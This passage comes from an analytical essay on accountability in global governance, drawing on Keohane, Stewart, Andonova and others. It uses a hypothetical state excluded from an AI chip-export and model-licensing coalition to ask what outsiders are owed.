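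The two models rarely conflict within a democracy, because the voters who give a government its power also live under its decisions. An election therefore satisfies both. Global institutions have no such election, so the models give different answers. When Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist, severely antagonised the US government, he had to resign. This was proper on the delegation model, since the United States is among the governments that created and fund the Bank. But the Bank also speaks of empowering poor people, which Grant and Keohane say suggests the participation model.

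Each model has a problem at the global level. States, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) did not receive their power from anyone who represented the world's population. If only those with delegated power were accountable, these actors would escape accountability, and in the coalition's case so would the companies that train the AI models. The participation model covers them, but it has no clear limit. Anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. National democracies avoid this problem because the people subject to a country's laws are generally the ones entitled to take part. No legal institution defines a world public in this way, and few people feel they belong to one. In surveys taken in seventy countries during the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world.

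Better democracy at home would not solve the problem for outsiders. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic governments are biased against non-citizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government serve its own voters can work against people abroad. Rich countries are also more democratic on average than poor ones, so relying on domestic democracy might widen the gap between them. A coalition of democracies could therefore be indifferent to N when it makes decisions about AI because it is so responsive to its own voters.

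### The seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane look for mechanisms that already operate in world politics and could be improved, rather than trying to design an ideal system.

| Mechanism | Account holder | Power-wielder | Cost imposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate official | Loss of career opportunities | The UN Secretary-General's authority within the UN |
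| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organisation and its head | Less freedom to act, or loss of office | Executive boards governing the World Bank and International Monetary Fund |
| Fiscal | Funding agency | Funded agency | A smaller or more restricted budget | States withholding their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Official or agency | From narrower authority to criminal penalties | International Criminal Court |
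| Market | Investors and consumers | Firm or government | Costlier capital, or none | Capital markets refusing to finance developing-country governments during financial crises |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker ties and less support from others | An independent certification body's check of Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individual or agency | Loss of reputation, prestige or self-esteem | The United States losing influence abroad by acting alone |

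The hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms rely mainly on delegation. The other three involve participation, by different people in each case. Grant and Keohane warn against treating these categories too rigidly. Legal accountability, for instance, also involves some participation where ordinary citizens can sue.

Hierarchical accountability works inside an organisation, where a superior can dismiss subordinates, cut their pay or narrow their tasks. Supervisory accountability works between organisations, and outsiders can sometimes use it indirectly. In the 1980s, environmentalists who opposed World Bank loans for dams pressed the Bank through its member states' political institutions. They could do this because legislators at home would listen to them, and a foreign government may find it harder to get such a hearing. Fiscal accountability has a long history. Control of money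 was fundamental to the rise of the English parliament in the seventeenth century.

A court reviews officials' conduct more narrowly than a supervisor does. It decides whether they obeyed the law and generally does not judge whether they acted wisely. The table lists courts as the account holder, but an injured party usually has to bring the case, so whether a court can hold officials to account depends heavily on who has the right to bring one.

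Investors and consumers exercise market accountability by taking their money elsewhere. Peer accountability depends on how much an organisation needs cooperation from others like it. The organisations held to account this way include NGOs that criticise others. In 1995, Greenpeace greatly overestimated the amount of oil on an installation that Shell planned to dispose of in the North Sea, and an independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure.

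Reputation plays some part in every mechanism, but it is also a separate category for cases in which little else is available. Keohane's example in the 2003 article is the United States Supreme Court. Its judges serve for life, have no superiors and cannot have their salaries cut. They must still justify their decisions in writing, and a devastating critique from other judges or legal scholars may act as a sanction. The article listed eight mechanisms. Two years later, Grant and Keohane left out one of them, elections, as irrelevant to present global institutions.

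A state outside a regime isn't the institution's superior, its supervisor or, normally, its funder, so it can't use the first three mechanisms in the table. It may have a right to go to court, and it can try to act as a peer or to influence public opinion, investors and customers.

### Highly accountable, but mainly to powerful states

Scholars of international relations usually describe multilateral organisations as weak compared with states, while critics of globalisation describe them as out of control. Grant and Keohane explain how both views could arise. They judge that multilateral organisations are probably the most accountable power-wielders in world politics, because states supervise them closely and supply much of their money. But these organisations answer mainly to powerful states, whose policies the critics object to. A stronger board would therefore make the World Bank more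 accountable, but it might leave poor farmers with even less influence.

Other power-wielders face weaker constraints. Consumers can put pressure on firms with famous brands, but much less on firms that are little known. Shareholders can discipline managers, but they have little reason to object to conduct that profits the firm and harms outsiders. NGOs depend on their donors and reputations, so the constraints on NGOs weaken as the organizations grow stronger.

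Informal networks of national officials, such as securities regulators, are among the least accountable. It is often unclear who gave them their powers, the public is not involved, and they usually lack transparency. Members whose interests differ may restrain one another, but Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation among members with similar interests could easily become collusion against outsiders. N should worry about this if the coalition starts as a loose arrangement among export-control offices that all want the same thing.

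How far outsiders can hold a state to account depends on its power. Poor states that need loans have to answer to their lenders. Self-financing autocracies that depend little on the rest of the world are very hard to hold to account. Powerful democracies answer to their own citizens, but in most fields the only external accountability they consistently face is to peers and public opinion. Before the Iraq war of 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. They failed because there was no firm agreement on what counted as legitimate conduct, and the United States had ample military force and a public that did not react badly to foreign criticism.

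The World Trade Organization is the main exception, because powerful states there have accepted rulings that bind them. Its negotiations also provide Grant and Keohane's most encouraging case. Rich countries paid farm subsidies worth seven times as much as all official development aid, and these severely harmed very poor countries. Poor countries imposed a negotiation constraint by refusing to make new trade agreements without concessions on subsidies. Rich governments also had difficulty defending the subsidies, partly because they had spent years criticising one another's protection of farmers. These pressures moved the organisation haltingly towards restricting subsidies. Outsiders can also accuse governments of hypocrisy, but they cannot withhold agreement as the poor countries did, because they take no part in the negotiations.

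Grant and Keohane base their finding that multilateral bodies are the most accountable on judgement and examples, not measurement. They report one attempt to measure accountability, a 2003 study by the One World Trust that scored eighteen multilateral bodies, firms and NGOs on eight criteria and found no significant difference between the three types. However, half the criteria concerned an organisation's relations with its own members and staff and half its relations with outsiders, so a combined score could hide the difference that matters here. The claim about who benefits, which Grant and Keohane put as "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves," has better support because it follows largely from how the mechanisms work.

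### Stewart's narrower test

Stewart accepts much of this analysis but argues that three of the seven mechanisms are not accountability. In his view, accountability requires an identified decision-maker who must give an account, an identified account holder who can demand it, and a sanction or other remedy if the conduct is deficient. Agreed standards, stated reasons and a fixed procedure are common but not essential. Voters, for example, can remove a politician without following any standard or explaining their choice.

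Five mechanisms meet this test: electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal. In the first four, someone has handed over authority or resources and can punish poor performance, ultimately by withdrawing or not renewing them. Legal accountability needs no such grant because the law itself creates the duty. A driver who injures a stranger, for example, owes compensation even though the stranger never gave the driver any power. A court may award money, order the wrongdoer to act or stop acting, or declare the conduct unlawful. International experience suggests that such a declaration can have significant practical effects even when nobody can enforce it.

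Stewart classes seven other practices as responsiveness measures. They make decision-makers heed outsiders without giving any particular outsider a right to an answer or a remedy:

- competition for customers and investors;
- competition between bodies that offer rival regulatory standards;
- the opinion of peers;
- public reputation;
- transparency;
- participation without a vote;
- the giving of reasons.

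Publication and consultation fail even Bovens's broader test. Stewart also excludes market pressure, because dissatisfied customers can stop buying but the firm doesn't have to explain itself to them. Keohane himself noted that market pressure works more through customers leaving than through demands for change. Bad publicity can be very damaging, but no identifiable person has a right to inflict that damage.

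On this view, membership with a vote also falls outside accountability, in the separate category of decision rules, because someone who helps make a decision cannot, to that extent, demand an account of it. If N joined the coalition and gained a vote on the chip rules, that vote would be more valuable than accountability for many purposes, but N would also share responsibility for the result.

A practice's name does not always show which category it belongs to. States in the Financial Action Task Force review one another's performance, and Stewart counts this as supervisory accountability, although "peer review" sounds like a responsiveness measure. Discipline of a doctor or lawyer by a professional body under fixed procedures also counts as accountability, while a colleague's low opinion does not.

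Stewart also argues that writers with longer lists contradict their own definitions. This is a fair criticism of Grant and Keohane, whose definition requires general recognition that the account holder is entitled to judge. Consumers who boycott a shoe company over its suppliers' working conditions have no recognised authority over the company. Grant and Keohane could reply that a boycott differs from a tariff negotiation because the consumers appeal to a shared standard of decent treatment and are not simply seeking a better price. That is a real difference, but a shared standard does not explain what gives the consumers authority to judge the company.

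Stewart expects that responsiveness measures and decision rules will often do more for neglected groups than accountability does, so the narrow definition is not meant to rank accountability above them. The categories are kept apart because weak and vulnerable people suffer most when others treat a chance of influence as a right. A powerful state can get an answer whatever its formal position, but a village or a small state may get one only if somebody is obliged to answer.

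### Keohane's reply

Stewart had circulated an early version of this argument in 2006, and Keohane (2006) replied that autumn in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*. He agreed that "accountability" had become such a fad that it could mean everything or nothing, but he had two objections to Stewart's solution.

One of Keohane's points was that a definition can be useful but cannot be correct. He compared himself to Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who uses words to mean whatever he chooses, and objected to the claim that transparency and participation "are not" accountability mechanisms. Ordinary usage would support calling them that, as Stewart's own complaints about the usage showed. Keohane preferred to distinguish "specific" accountability, where an account holder has defined entitlements, from "diffuse" accountability, where peers, markets or public opinion apply pressure.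 He had found a similar distinction useful in earlier work on reciprocity between states.

Keohane's other objection, which he thought more important, was that Stewart had divided the mechanisms into two classes where Keohane saw a continuum. He proposed ranking them by how much an account holder can affect the power-wielder by providing or withholding resources. At the strong end, the account holder can remove the power-wielder from office or prevent effective action, while at the weak end it can only make action harder. Supervisors usually belong near the strong end and public opinion near the weak end, but tenured academics, for instance, care more about peer review and their reputations than about their nominal supervisors. A sharp division might lead people to assume that formal mechanisms are always more effective, and any dividing line would seem arbitrary.

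Keohane called the disagreement over names "really not very important substantively", but Stewart kept the distinction in the published article. Stewart concedes there that accountability can be defined in different ways and thanks Keohane for the reminder about Humpty Dumpty, but also quotes Alice's doubt that words can mean so many different things. Two kinds of accountability would be possible in theory, but Stewart expects people would soon blur them in practice.

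Keohane and Stewart are largely measuring different things. Keohane's continuum shows how much a power-wielder stands to lose, while Stewart's line shows whether anyone in particular has a right to make it account for its actions. A mechanism can have one feature without the other. Losing access to foreign credit may ruin a government even though no lender had a right to an explanation from it. Conversely, a government may carry on as before after losing a case in an international court, even though the claimant was fully entitled to bring it. Outsiders therefore need to know both how strong a mechanism is and whether they have a right to use it.

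For an outsider, though, Stewart's question deserves more attention than Keohane's memo gives it. Peer, market and reputational pressure depend on other people's willingness to penalize the coalition. If journalists lose interest in N or investors find the coalition profitable, the pressure fades, and N can't demand that it resume. A right to bring a complaint survives a change in public mood. Keohane's warning still applies to the choice of tactics, since N would be foolish to spend years on a tribunal that the coalition ignores if a few large customers could change the coalition's conduct in a month.

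### What the narrow definition leaves to outsiders

Under Stewart's definition, legal accountability is nearly the only kind available to outsiders. Outsiders did not elect the officials, do not employ them, did not delegate authority to them and do not fund them, so they cannot use the four mechanisms that depend on a grant. Some NGOs are exceptions because they founded or funded a regulatory body themselves, for example to set environmental and labour standards for global supply chains. These NGOs can hold the body to account because they are no longer outsiders.

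Legal remedies are limited too. An outsider may claim compensation for harm or ask a court or tribunal to review a decision. International organisations assert immunity from compensation claims in national courts, and international law makes them liable only for acts it treats as wrongful. Private regulators are more exposed, because people can sue them under ordinary contract, tort and competition law. Neither set of rules fits informal networks of officials well, and Stewart notes that the principles of liability developed for states now extend to international organisations but not to such networks. An AI coalition without a founding treaty might therefore be harder to sue than one with a formal organisation.

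Review has been growing, but Stewart describes it as episodic and not consistently available. Powerful members sometimes create a reviewing body to make sure staff follow the members' rules, but more often they oppose creating one.

Kingsbury noted that complaints help members check their agents, but Stewart thinks this explains only part of why review matters. People entitled to complain can pursue their own interests, and reviewing bodies have some freedom to decide against their creators' wishes. Members' interest in control also doesn't explain review by courts they did not set up. A tribunal could therefore be worth having for N even if the coalition created it for its own purposes, provided its rules let N bring a case.

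Stewart leaves weaker states aside, but the four mechanisms are closed to N for the same reasons. A government may have more ways to reach a court than a village does, for example if it and a coalition member have both accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction.

The choice of definition affects what the coalition can claim about itself. Suppose it publishes an annual report, invites comments from anyone and attracts regular criticism in the foreign press. Under the broad definition, it could claim, with some justice, to be accountable to the whole world. Under Stewart's definition, it would have to admit that it is accountable to its members and, at best, responsive to everyone else. The second description is more useful to N because it shows that N still has nothing it can enforce.

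### Recent work on the scope of accountability

*The scope of accountability of international organisations* (Andonova 2025) proposes mapping who can demand an account from an organisation, for what and by which mechanisms, and then studying how these relationships affect one another. This reflects a shift in later research away from the question of whether international organisations are accountable. An organisation's scope may be narrow, with a few states on a governing board making all the demands, or it may include assemblies, NGOs, private donors and the people affected by its work, and it can change over time. Account holders must be able to pass judgement and impose consequences, but Andonova counts learning as a consequence as well as sanctions. This is looser than Stewart's test, under which an organisation that only learned from its mistakes would not have been held to account.

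On this map, only member states have legal authority to supervise an international organisation. External groups mostly have informal mechanisms, such as press campaigns, monitoring and competition for donations, although some organisations have added formal complaints procedures. Andonova marks legal accountability, the one mechanism that Stewart leaves to outsiders, as "not directly applicable" because of immunity. They differ partly because they classify the same procedures differently. Andonova lists complaints and redress procedures, including the World Bank's Inspection Panel, as administrative mechanisms, whereas Stewart treats review by the Panel as a form of legal accountability.

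Andonova then proposes three conditions that shape an organisation's scope. The most important for outsiders is the power of its leading members. When a few strong states can make an organisation answer to them, others may lose access, especially if their aims conflict. Critics of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank argued in the early 2000s that strong accountability to large shareholders had, in effect, disenfranchised the people who were hurt by austerity. But strong states can also use their influence to let others in, as they did when they backed the creation of the Inspection Panel, so a dominant member may also be an outsider's most effective ally.

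Assemblies and local offices also give more people a place to question an organisation. In 1953, powerful donors doubted whether UNICEF, which had helped children in post-war Europe, should become a permanent UN agency. Developing countries used the UN General Assembly to argue that children elsewhere urgently needed it, and UNICEF survived. But when a body answers to many audiences, its officials can shift blame from one audience to another until no one is clearly responsible.

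The last condition is public attention, which often follows a scandal, as when a UN mission brought cholera to a population already devastated by an earthquake. Andonova expects such attention to win recognition for the people affected more often than it improves the mechanisms they can use. An agency may respond with public relations while its governing body does little. Attention can still lead to new procedures if the governments in charge want change.

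Andonova supports these propositions with examples and offers them for other researchers to test. They also concern organisations whose account holders are mainly member states, donors, NGOs, peer organisations and affected populations. A government that the members have deliberately kept out doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. It could claim to speak for an affected population, but the members might then ask why they owe that population an account, and whether its government is the right body to demand one.

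## Who outside an institution is owed an account

When an outsider complains about a regime, the members can ask why they should answer to that outsider. Lawyers and philosophers have defended four replies, based on the consent of states, the effects of a decision, subjection to rules, and duties that come with power itself. The replies support different claims. State N might claim a vote on the coalition's rules, a hearing in which the coalition must consider N's evidence before deciding, or only reasons, which N could examine and dispute afterwards. An objection that defeats the claim to a vote may not defeat the claims to a hearing or to reasons.

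### Consent and third states

On the consent view, a regime answers only to the states that agreed to it, much as under the delegation model. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties fits this view. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because Article 36 requires the parties' intent but presumes the third state's assent until it indicates otherwise. Article 37 limits the parties' power to change or revoke these obligations and rights, and Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become binding on third states as customary law.

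These articles protect N from having to license its own developers, but they do little to support its complaint about being denied exports. The export bar binds the members' exporters and requires nothing of N. General international law leaves states largely free to choose their trading partners, unless a trade treaty limits them.

N's complaint of exposure has more support in general law, because states must take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it had not warned them of mines in its waters. A member that knew a dangerous model had escaped and said nothing might be in a similar position. But N cannot enforce the members' promises to one another about safe training, because the general rule in Article 34 is that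 a treaty gives non-members neither rights nor obligations. N could ask the members to use Article 36 to add a right for every endangered state to be warned, which N could then rely on without joining the treaty.

The consent view also has a moral version. Some lawyers hold that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it by the proper legal procedure. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which an institution has if it is justified in making rules and others have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. The paper rejects the lawyers' view and argues that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on.

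A defender of consent could answer that requiring every state's agreement at least stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. They add that weak states have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting outside one. This second point is less persuasive for N, because the powerful states act through an institution where N has no seat from which to restrain them.

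Counting only the consent of democracies would not solve the problem. A weak democracy's choice to join the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary if staying out would seriously harm it, and many of the people whom global institutions affect don't live in democracies at all. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. A coalition of such democracies could meet that condition without considering N.

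### Everyone affected

Many democratic theorists start by asking whom a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces this approach's appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray describe people whose interests a democracy profoundly affects but who have no democratic means of influence because of its territorial structure. N's residents fit this description well.

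The principle comes from a maxim of Roman law, *quod omnes tangit*, that what touches all should be heard and agreed to by all. As Stewart recounts, the maxim applied where a ward had several guardians or a property had several owners. In medieval England, people invoked it for church offices and for the government of the realm. Members of the community still had to receive notice and a chance to take part, but their actual consent was no longer required. Both versions applied to a known group, such as the owners of a field, but no such group contains everyone whom a global body affects.

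*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) argues that nobody can identify in advance the people a decision will affect, because that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin's solution is to give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That would include nearly everyone on nearly every question, which Goodin accepts as an ideal. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) argues that an ideal democracy would not limit who may vote, but would limit what they may vote on.

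Grant and Keohane treat the same result as a reason to reject a general right to participate, which would admit petrol buyers to OPEC meetings and everyone affected by interest rates to central bank meetings. The objection is convincing against a right to vote but less convincing against a right to be heard, because a central bank can read submissions from people who have no vote on interest rates. Grant and Keohane themselves suggest that those affected could participate through procedures like notice and comment, or through disclosure that lets the press examine an institution's work.

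A supporter of votes could reply that the petrol buyer's vote should count for very little. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the greater their stake in a decision. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, to spread across decisions as they choose. Either rule would make the OPEC example less absurd. But somebody would have to measure the stakes or administer the votes, and the coalition would hardly trust N to report its own stake honestly.

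The principle also applies to people, not governments. Keohane observes that equal votes for China and Cameroon would violate the equality of individuals. If the principle justifies votes on the chip rules, those votes belong to N's residents, and N's government can claim to cast them only if it represents those residents.

The principle covers both complaints, because N's hospitals lose chips they need and its residents live with whatever the members train. Goodin's inclusion of possible effects helps particularly with exposure, since N can show that its people have an interest before any accident happens. But people in every other country could make the same claim, so the principle does not explain why N should have more say than any of them.

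### Everyone subjected

A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a rule binds or coerces. OPEC doesn't give orders to motorists, so they would have no say in its decisions. This principle is closer to national democracy, but it still includes some foreigners. Goodin points out that a state's laws can bind people in another country who had no part in making them.

The debate about immigration shows why the definition of "coerce" matters. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued that a state that controls its borders with force and threats coerces the foreigners it keeps out as well as its own citizens, and therefore owes both groups a democratic justification in which foreigners can take part. David Miller, another political philosopher, replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that coercion forces a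 person to do a particular thing, while a border usually only prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them other options.

The chip ban is even further from coercion than a border is. Border guards may use force against a person trying to enter, whereas the coalition threatens only its own exporters with penalties. A hospital in N that cannot buy chips faces no threat from anyone. So even on Abizadeh's view, a bare refusal to sell probably does not coerce N.

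Two changes to the policy could alter this. The coalition might attach rules to chips after sale, such as by forbidding N's firms to resell them or by keeping the ability to disable them remotely. Users in N would then live under the coalition's rules. The coalition might also offer chips only if N closes a laboratory or accepts foreign inspectors, and it would then be pressing N to do a particular thing. N's case would be even stronger if nobody else sold comparable chips. Buchanan and Keohane's remark about the World Trade Organization applies here too, since consent means little when refusal is very damaging. The coalition could answer that nobody is obliged to sell N anything, so attaching conditions to a sale takes nothing away from N. Whether the offer is coercive would then depend on whether N had a prior claim to the chips, which the principle cannot settle.

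The principle does not cover exposure to risk. Licensing a developer to train a model in a member state does not require anyone in N to do anything, and the developer is not threatening N to change its behaviour. Under the principle, an official who inspects a data centre in N twice a year would therefore owe its people more than a company whose model could disable their electricity supply. The principle may explain why people who must obey a rule should help to make it, but given this result, it cannot be a complete account of what the powerful owe to outsiders.

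### States as trustees

The consent, effects and subjection approaches all begin by sorting outsiders into those with a claim and those without. Another approach begins with whoever holds the power. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2011) argues that a state is a trustee for humanity at large as well as for its own citizens. When it makes a policy with effects abroad, it must take foreign interests into account even if no treaty requires this. A fuller version with the same main title (Benvenisti, 2013) explains why the older idea of sovereignty no longer works. That idea took shape when distances were large and states aimed to be self-sufficient. Benvenisti compares it to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts.

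Colonial powers also claimed to act as trustees, usually for the people they ruled. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti replies that his version invites foreigners to have a voice and does not permit one state to intervene in another. A coalition might say that it holds advanced AI in trust for humanity and that N must therefore do without it. Under Benvenisti's theory, trusteeship gives N a claim to influence how the coalition's members reason about their own policies, but it gives the coalition no authority over N.

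The theory has gained some support in law. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Benvenisti's research project, international law already imposes some duties of this kind on states without acknowledging them as such. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti's *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) argues that the opinion supports the theory by rejecting the view that sovereigns have purely domestic responsibilities. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations and an advisory opinion does not bind states.

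Trusteeship covers both of N's complaints. It also applies to each member state separately, so N can take its complaint to the state whose officials refuse the chips or license the training run, even if the coalition is not a legal entity. However, a state can consider N's interests and still decide in favor of its own citizens, so the theory supports giving N a hearing and reasons, but not a vote.

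### External accountability and the limits of regard

External accountability, in Keohane's terms, is an organisation's accountability to the people it affects rather than to those who delegated power to it. He thinks this kind matters most morally. Sovereignty has traditionally protected states from it. Keohane (2002) points out in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations* that good internal accountability, to those who delegated the power, does not provide external accountability. Greenpeace, for example, campaigned against fur sealing with the support of its members, mostly people in rich countries, and the campaign damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunters in the Arctic.

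The term "external accountability" describes what outsiders lack, but not which outsiders should have it. Keohane also warns that too much accountability can stop an organisation from doing its work. N therefore needs an argument that distinguishes its claim from everyone else's, and Stewart's account of disregard comes closer to providing one.

Stewart argues that global bodies made up wholly or partly of public authorities should presumptively consider everyone with a significant stake in their decisions. Private bodies may have the same duty, depending on how much power they hold and whether any public authority can correct them. At a minimum, the decision-maker must find out about the effects on the people entitled to consideration, weigh the benefits and burdens of the alternatives, and be satisfied that the relevant norms justify any harm it imposes. A body can disregard people by failing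 to ask, listen or explain, or by reaching a decision that unjustifiably harms them.

For Stewart, this duty does not extend to trivial effects, such as those that many technical standards have on people outside the industry. Claims to regard are overwhelming when a decision seriously harms an identifiable group, as when a dam destroys a community. They are weaker when the harm is spread thinly over many people, though Stewart adds that the total harm can be significant.

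A body's mission also limits what it must consider. The World Trade Organization exists to open markets, and the norms of a market economy do not protect firms from competition, so it may disregard firms ruined by cheaper foreign rivals. It may also disregard some environmental effects of trade because they are beyond its competence. Stewart accepts that no other body might deal with those effects, and that it might not be practicable to fill this gap by adding duties to existing bodies.

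Neither limit easily rules out N's complaint that it was denied chips. Losing the chips needed for medical research is not trivial, and the coalition cannot treat N's loss as a side effect outside its mission when the purpose of the export bar is to keep chips from states like N. The coalition can still try to justify the loss, but only after considering it.

Exposure is more difficult because the possible harm is grave but uncertain, and it falls on the whole world. If the coalition's charter commits it to preventing dangerous AI everywhere, the risk to N is plainly within its mission. If the charter mentions only the safety of members' citizens, the coalition could say that N's safety is somebody else's responsibility. This is a weakness in Stewart's limit, because the members write the charter and could narrow their duties by narrowing their stated purpose. A body should have to consider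 the dangers it licenses whatever its mission, though its mission should excuse it from tackling problems it did not create.

Stewart leaves weaker states aside, so N's government cannot simply claim regard for itself, but it can present its residents' interests. These include material interests, such as health and security, and concerns about dignity and justice.

### Legitimacy and the duty to explain

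Buchanan and Keohane reject consent as sufficient for legitimacy and propose a "Complex Standard", which combines the continuing consent of democracies with three substantive tests. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.

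Integrity is the most useful of these tests for judging denial. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. If the coalition sold chips to an ally whose safety record was worse than N's, N could accuse it of similar favoritism. N could not rely on need alone. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The coalition does not have a duty to supply chips merely because it controls them and N's hospitals need them.

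N could object to its exposure by appealing to a right to physical security, but it is unclear whether licensing a risky training run violates anyone's rights before harm occurs. N would also struggle to prove how large the risk is, because the members and their developers hold most of the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane's standard addresses this difficulty, since outsiders who cannot judge an institution's conduct can often tell whether it is withholding the information they would need. Withholding it gives them reason to distrust the institution, just as a used-car buyer has reason to distrust a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

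A legitimate institution must therefore publicly justify its most controversial and consequential policies and allow timely criticism. It must also let people challenge the terms of its accountability, including who is owed an account, so N could contest its own exclusion. The presumption in favour of openness is very strong but rebuttable, so the coalition could keep some technical details secret. Buchanan and Keohane do not require an institution to let everyone it affects take part in judging its goals and policies, although they expect their standard to create more opportunities to do so. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise argues that international institutions can gain some legitimacy from what they achieve, even if they are not democratic and do not rest on free and fair agreement.

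These arguments give the coalition a practical reason to explain itself. It needs N not to buy smuggled chips or shelter developers who want to avoid a licence, though it does not need N to obey its licensing rules. If the coalition refuses to justify its policies, it can hardly claim that N has a moral duty not to interfere with them. This incentive weakens as the coalition becomes more able to stop smuggling by force, because it then has less need of N's restraint.

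### Which claims the arguments support

| Argument | A vote for outsiders | A hearing | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | If a treaty grants it, or perhaps where an activity threatens harm across borders | If a treaty grants them |
| All affected | Yes, for people and not for states | Yes | Yes, so that people can use their say well |
| All subjected | Yes, where the rules bind or coerce people outside | Yes, in the same cases | Yes, in the same cases |
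| Trusteeship | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regard (Stewart) | Seldom practicable | Yes, for serious harm to an identifiable group | Yes, as evidence of real consideration |
| Legitimacy (Buchanan and Keohane) | No | A chance to criticise policies and the terms of accountability | Yes, for the most consequential policies |

N would do best to ask for reasons and a hearing, because it can justify both requests without first settling who belongs to a global electorate. It has a strong case for a vote only if the coalition starts to govern conduct inside N.

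Stewart sees a strong case for a right to be heard for its own sake when a body singles out a person for punishment, as in a doping case, but a much weaker one when it makes a general rule that affects many people. To support this, he quotes a 1915 opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the United States Supreme Court, which held that a group of taxpayers had no constitutional right to be heard before officials sharply raised their taxes. Holmes reasoned that a complex society cannot practically hear everyone whom a rule affects, and that people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule."

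The coalition could use the first half of this reasoning against N, but the second half helps N. Holmes's taxpayers could do without a hearing because they could vote against the people who taxed them. N's residents have no such power over the coalition, so they need a hearing more. A hearing would also be easier to arrange if N's government, or groups that its residents trust more, could speak for them, because the coalition would not have to hear millions of people one by one.

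## The objection that fair procedure can protect unequal power

N could get its hearing and still be denied chips. The coalition might then cite the hearing as proof that it had treated N fairly, and other states might stop objecting to the export bar. Critics have warned of this danger since the early days of GAL, and some of them wrote for the programme. Kingsbury and Krisch (2006) acknowledged in their *Introduction* that the papers in the programme's 2006 symposium were often critical.

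### Fair hearings under unfair rules

*Co-option and Resistance* (Chimni 2005) argues from a third world perspective that GAL can make an unjust order look better than it is. On this view, international law has an imperial character because a transnational capitalist class shapes it to its own advantage. GAL is part of that law, so the same class will have the most influence over how it develops and the most money to spend on using it. Chimni particularly objects to excluding the content of substantive rules from the field. Someone who studies only procedure may see institutions opening up and conclude that they are becoming fairer to poor countries, even if the rules still favour rich ones.

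The *Shrimp/Turtle* case is the main example. Kingsbury and colleagues welcomed the ruling because it required the United States to hear the countries whose shrimp it was keeping out. Chimni regards it as a defeat for those countries. Earlier rulings on tuna had not accepted that a state could restrict imports unilaterally to protect the environment, but this one did. The importing state had to negotiate with the exporters first, but they could not stop the measure by refusing to agree. Chimni quotes the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer, who pointed out that the US State Department revised its procedures to satisfy the tribunal and went on requiring foreign fishermen to use the turtle-protection devices that American law prescribed. Shaffer worried more broadly that a powerful state can complete every formal step without seriously considering anyone's views, and that an international tribunal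 will struggle to detect this.

A defender of GAL could say that the shrimp exporters lost because of the substantive ruling, and that the hearing did them no harm. But the tribunal accepted the restriction on condition that there was a hearing, so the ruling and the hearing are hard to separate. Similarly, if N challenged the export bar under a trade treaty, a tribunal might uphold it partly because the coalition had consulted N.

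Fair procedure also achieves less when the substantive law lets strong states avoid the result. Developing countries have sought a bigger part in writing the Codex food standards. But Chimni notes that World Trade Organization members may apply stricter standards than Codex's if they assess the risks and give a scientific justification. Exporters can therefore get the standard they want at Codex and still face a stricter one at the border. Codex standards are also hard to change once agreed, so a country that gains influence late has to live with earlier decisions. Compliance can also cost more than a government has budgeted. One government analysis estimated that training Sri Lanka's 70,000 spice traders would cost about $1.95 million, when the government had budgeted $24,000.

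### Procedure as a tool of resistance

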